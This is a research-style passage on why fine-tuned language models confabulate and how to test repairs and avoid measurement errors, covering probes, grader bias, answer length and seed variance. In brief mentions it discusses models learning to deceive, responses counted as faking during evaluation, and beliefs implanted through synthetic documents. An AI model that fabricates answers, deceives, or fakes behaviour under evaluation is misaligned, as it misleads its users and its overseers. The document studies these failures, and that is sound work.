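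If the main fault is damaged knowledge, restoring facts should turn wrong answers back into right ones, while restoring caution would only replace them with abstentions. If the fault is a learned default or failed control, restoring caution should remove most fabrications while losing few right answers, and restoring facts should hardly affect questions about things the model never knew. If the signal is weak, extra caution will remove fabrications only by suppressing many right answers too. Neither repair directly addresses dishonesty. To address it, the researchers could retrain the model on true answers to questions it already knows.

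This would separate better checking from better learning, which the trial of feedback for confabulating patients could not do.

Some evidence suggests that a model can lose its caution without losing its knowledge. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei found that pushing the model's activations away from refusal turned most refusals into confabulations but left its correct answers intact. The closest precedent for the repair test is *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, in which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model then often answered questions that have no answer. About 60 steps of training on "I don't know" answers restored much of its honesty score, and probes trained on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but had stopped expressing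 this.

They also developed a repair that resets selected parameters to their values from before fine-tuning. Their main score, F1, rises when a model refuses unanswerable questions and falls when it refuses answerable ones. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything still scores 67%. The table shows refusal rates calculated from their scores, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

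| Version of the model | False premises refused | Sound premises refused | d′ | Invented concepts refused | Real concepts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 50% | 26% | 0.6 | 24% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Then trained on "I don't know" | 86% | 65% | 0.7 | 98% | 89% | 0.8 |
| Selected parameters restored instead | 89% | 71% | 0.7 | 82% | 46% | 1.0 |

The model mostly regained a general readiness to refuse. Training on "I don't know" barely improved its ability to tell false premises from sound ones, and afterwards it refused 89% of questions about real concepts. Restoring parameters produced refusals that were more selective for invented concepts. It also left accuracy on HotpotQA almost unchanged (30.3%, compared with 30.7% after fine-tuning), whereas the "I don't know" training reduced it to 27.1%. These results suggest that caution is easy to restore, but they are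 weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model still had a good signal of when to refuse and had only stopped using it.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

A probe can make accurate predictions from features of the question alone, without detecting what the model knows. Kazei therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question's wording and basic information such as its subject. The probe was only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether Qwen3 1.7B would answer correctly. The margin was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, and 16.3 points for the same prediction in Gemma 2 2B. Only this margin is evidence of an internal signal. Even a probe that beats the classifiers may track familiarity rather than truth, so the known and unknown items should include the confident errors about famous people that Cheang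 and colleagues found hard to detect.

Graders can also create false effects. If a grader counts abstentions as errors, a more cautious model will look less truthful. Kazei found that pushing Qwen's activations towards refusal made it begin every answer like a refusal, but only about a third of the answers were refusals. Graders therefore need to read the whole answer.

Answer length could also distort the results. Cacioli's automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to detect correct answers inside longer sentences. Before Cacioli corrected this, the least accurate models seemed to have the most informative confidence. After the correction, that pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. In the proposed experiment, fine-tuning on short answers could change the length of a model's replies, which would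 look like a change in knowledge with such a scorer.

Small tests and single training runs make results erratic. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, 31% of Llama's responses counted as faking during evaluation after training on correct code, 7% after subtly flawed code and 31% after severely flawed code. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 16, 1 of 15 and 4 of 13 responses. The proposed experiment should include at least five runs per training set, each with a different random seed, and treat the run, not the question, as the unit of comparison.

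A single fine-tuning run can settle little, as a preregistered study shows. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 651 science questions to make its confidence more informative, with controls trained on geography or on mixed subjects. The gap between the model's average confidence in right and wrong science answers doubled, but its measured sensitivity did not improve. Its sensitivity was 0.04 lower than that of the mixed-subject control, but the interval ran from −0.46 to 0.42, wide enough to include a substantial advantage or disadvantage. The study also found that one common measure of monitoring, which divides by task performance, ranked subjects quite differently when the same model ran at a different numerical precision. The AUC ranked them identically at both precisions, so it is a safer choice.

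Several causes may operate at once, and one can turn into another. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models come to remember falsehoods they produced earlier in training. What began as a guess may then look like a stored belief. The copy trained on false answers may also come to believe them. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama updated its beliefs after training on synthetic documents, even though it rated many of them as highly likely to be machine-written. Researchers who measured the model only at the end of training could mistake an honest error for a lie, or the reverse. Testing belief, threshold and forced accuracy at several points during training would show which changed first.

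### What would count against a general disposition

The clearest evidence against a general disposition would be a copy that makes up more places than the control copy but no more laws, diseases or films, because it would have learned a habit only about places. If it invented answers on every subject but only to short questions, the habit would be tied to that format. If the effect needed some other cue from the training data, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the habit would be tied to that cue.

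Some results would look like a general disposition but have another explanation. If the copy trained on familiar true answers fabricated just as much, the cause would be fine-tuning in general rather than practice at answering without knowledge. If forced accuracy fell and the extra errors were all on questions the model used to answer correctly, lost knowledge would be enough to explain them. If only the copy trained on false answers about Milan fabricated more, while still favouring the truth in multiple choice, the model would be better described as having learned to deceive.

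Results that differ in direction between subjects would also be a problem for the idea of a general disposition. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, the model got better at judging newspaper and textbook material, but on chat messages it tended to rate human texts as more likely than AI texts to come from an AI. An average over the three would have hidden this, so the proposed experiment should report each subject separately.

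Finding no spread to untrained subjects would count against a general disposition only if the experiment was large enough to detect it. With 200 unknown items per copy of the model, a rise in fabrication from 16% to 20% is within the margin of error, which is about seven points. With 2,000 items, the margin falls to just over two points. If several runs of that size showed no rise on any untrained subject, it would be hard to argue that training the model to invent places had made it more inclined to confabulate in general.
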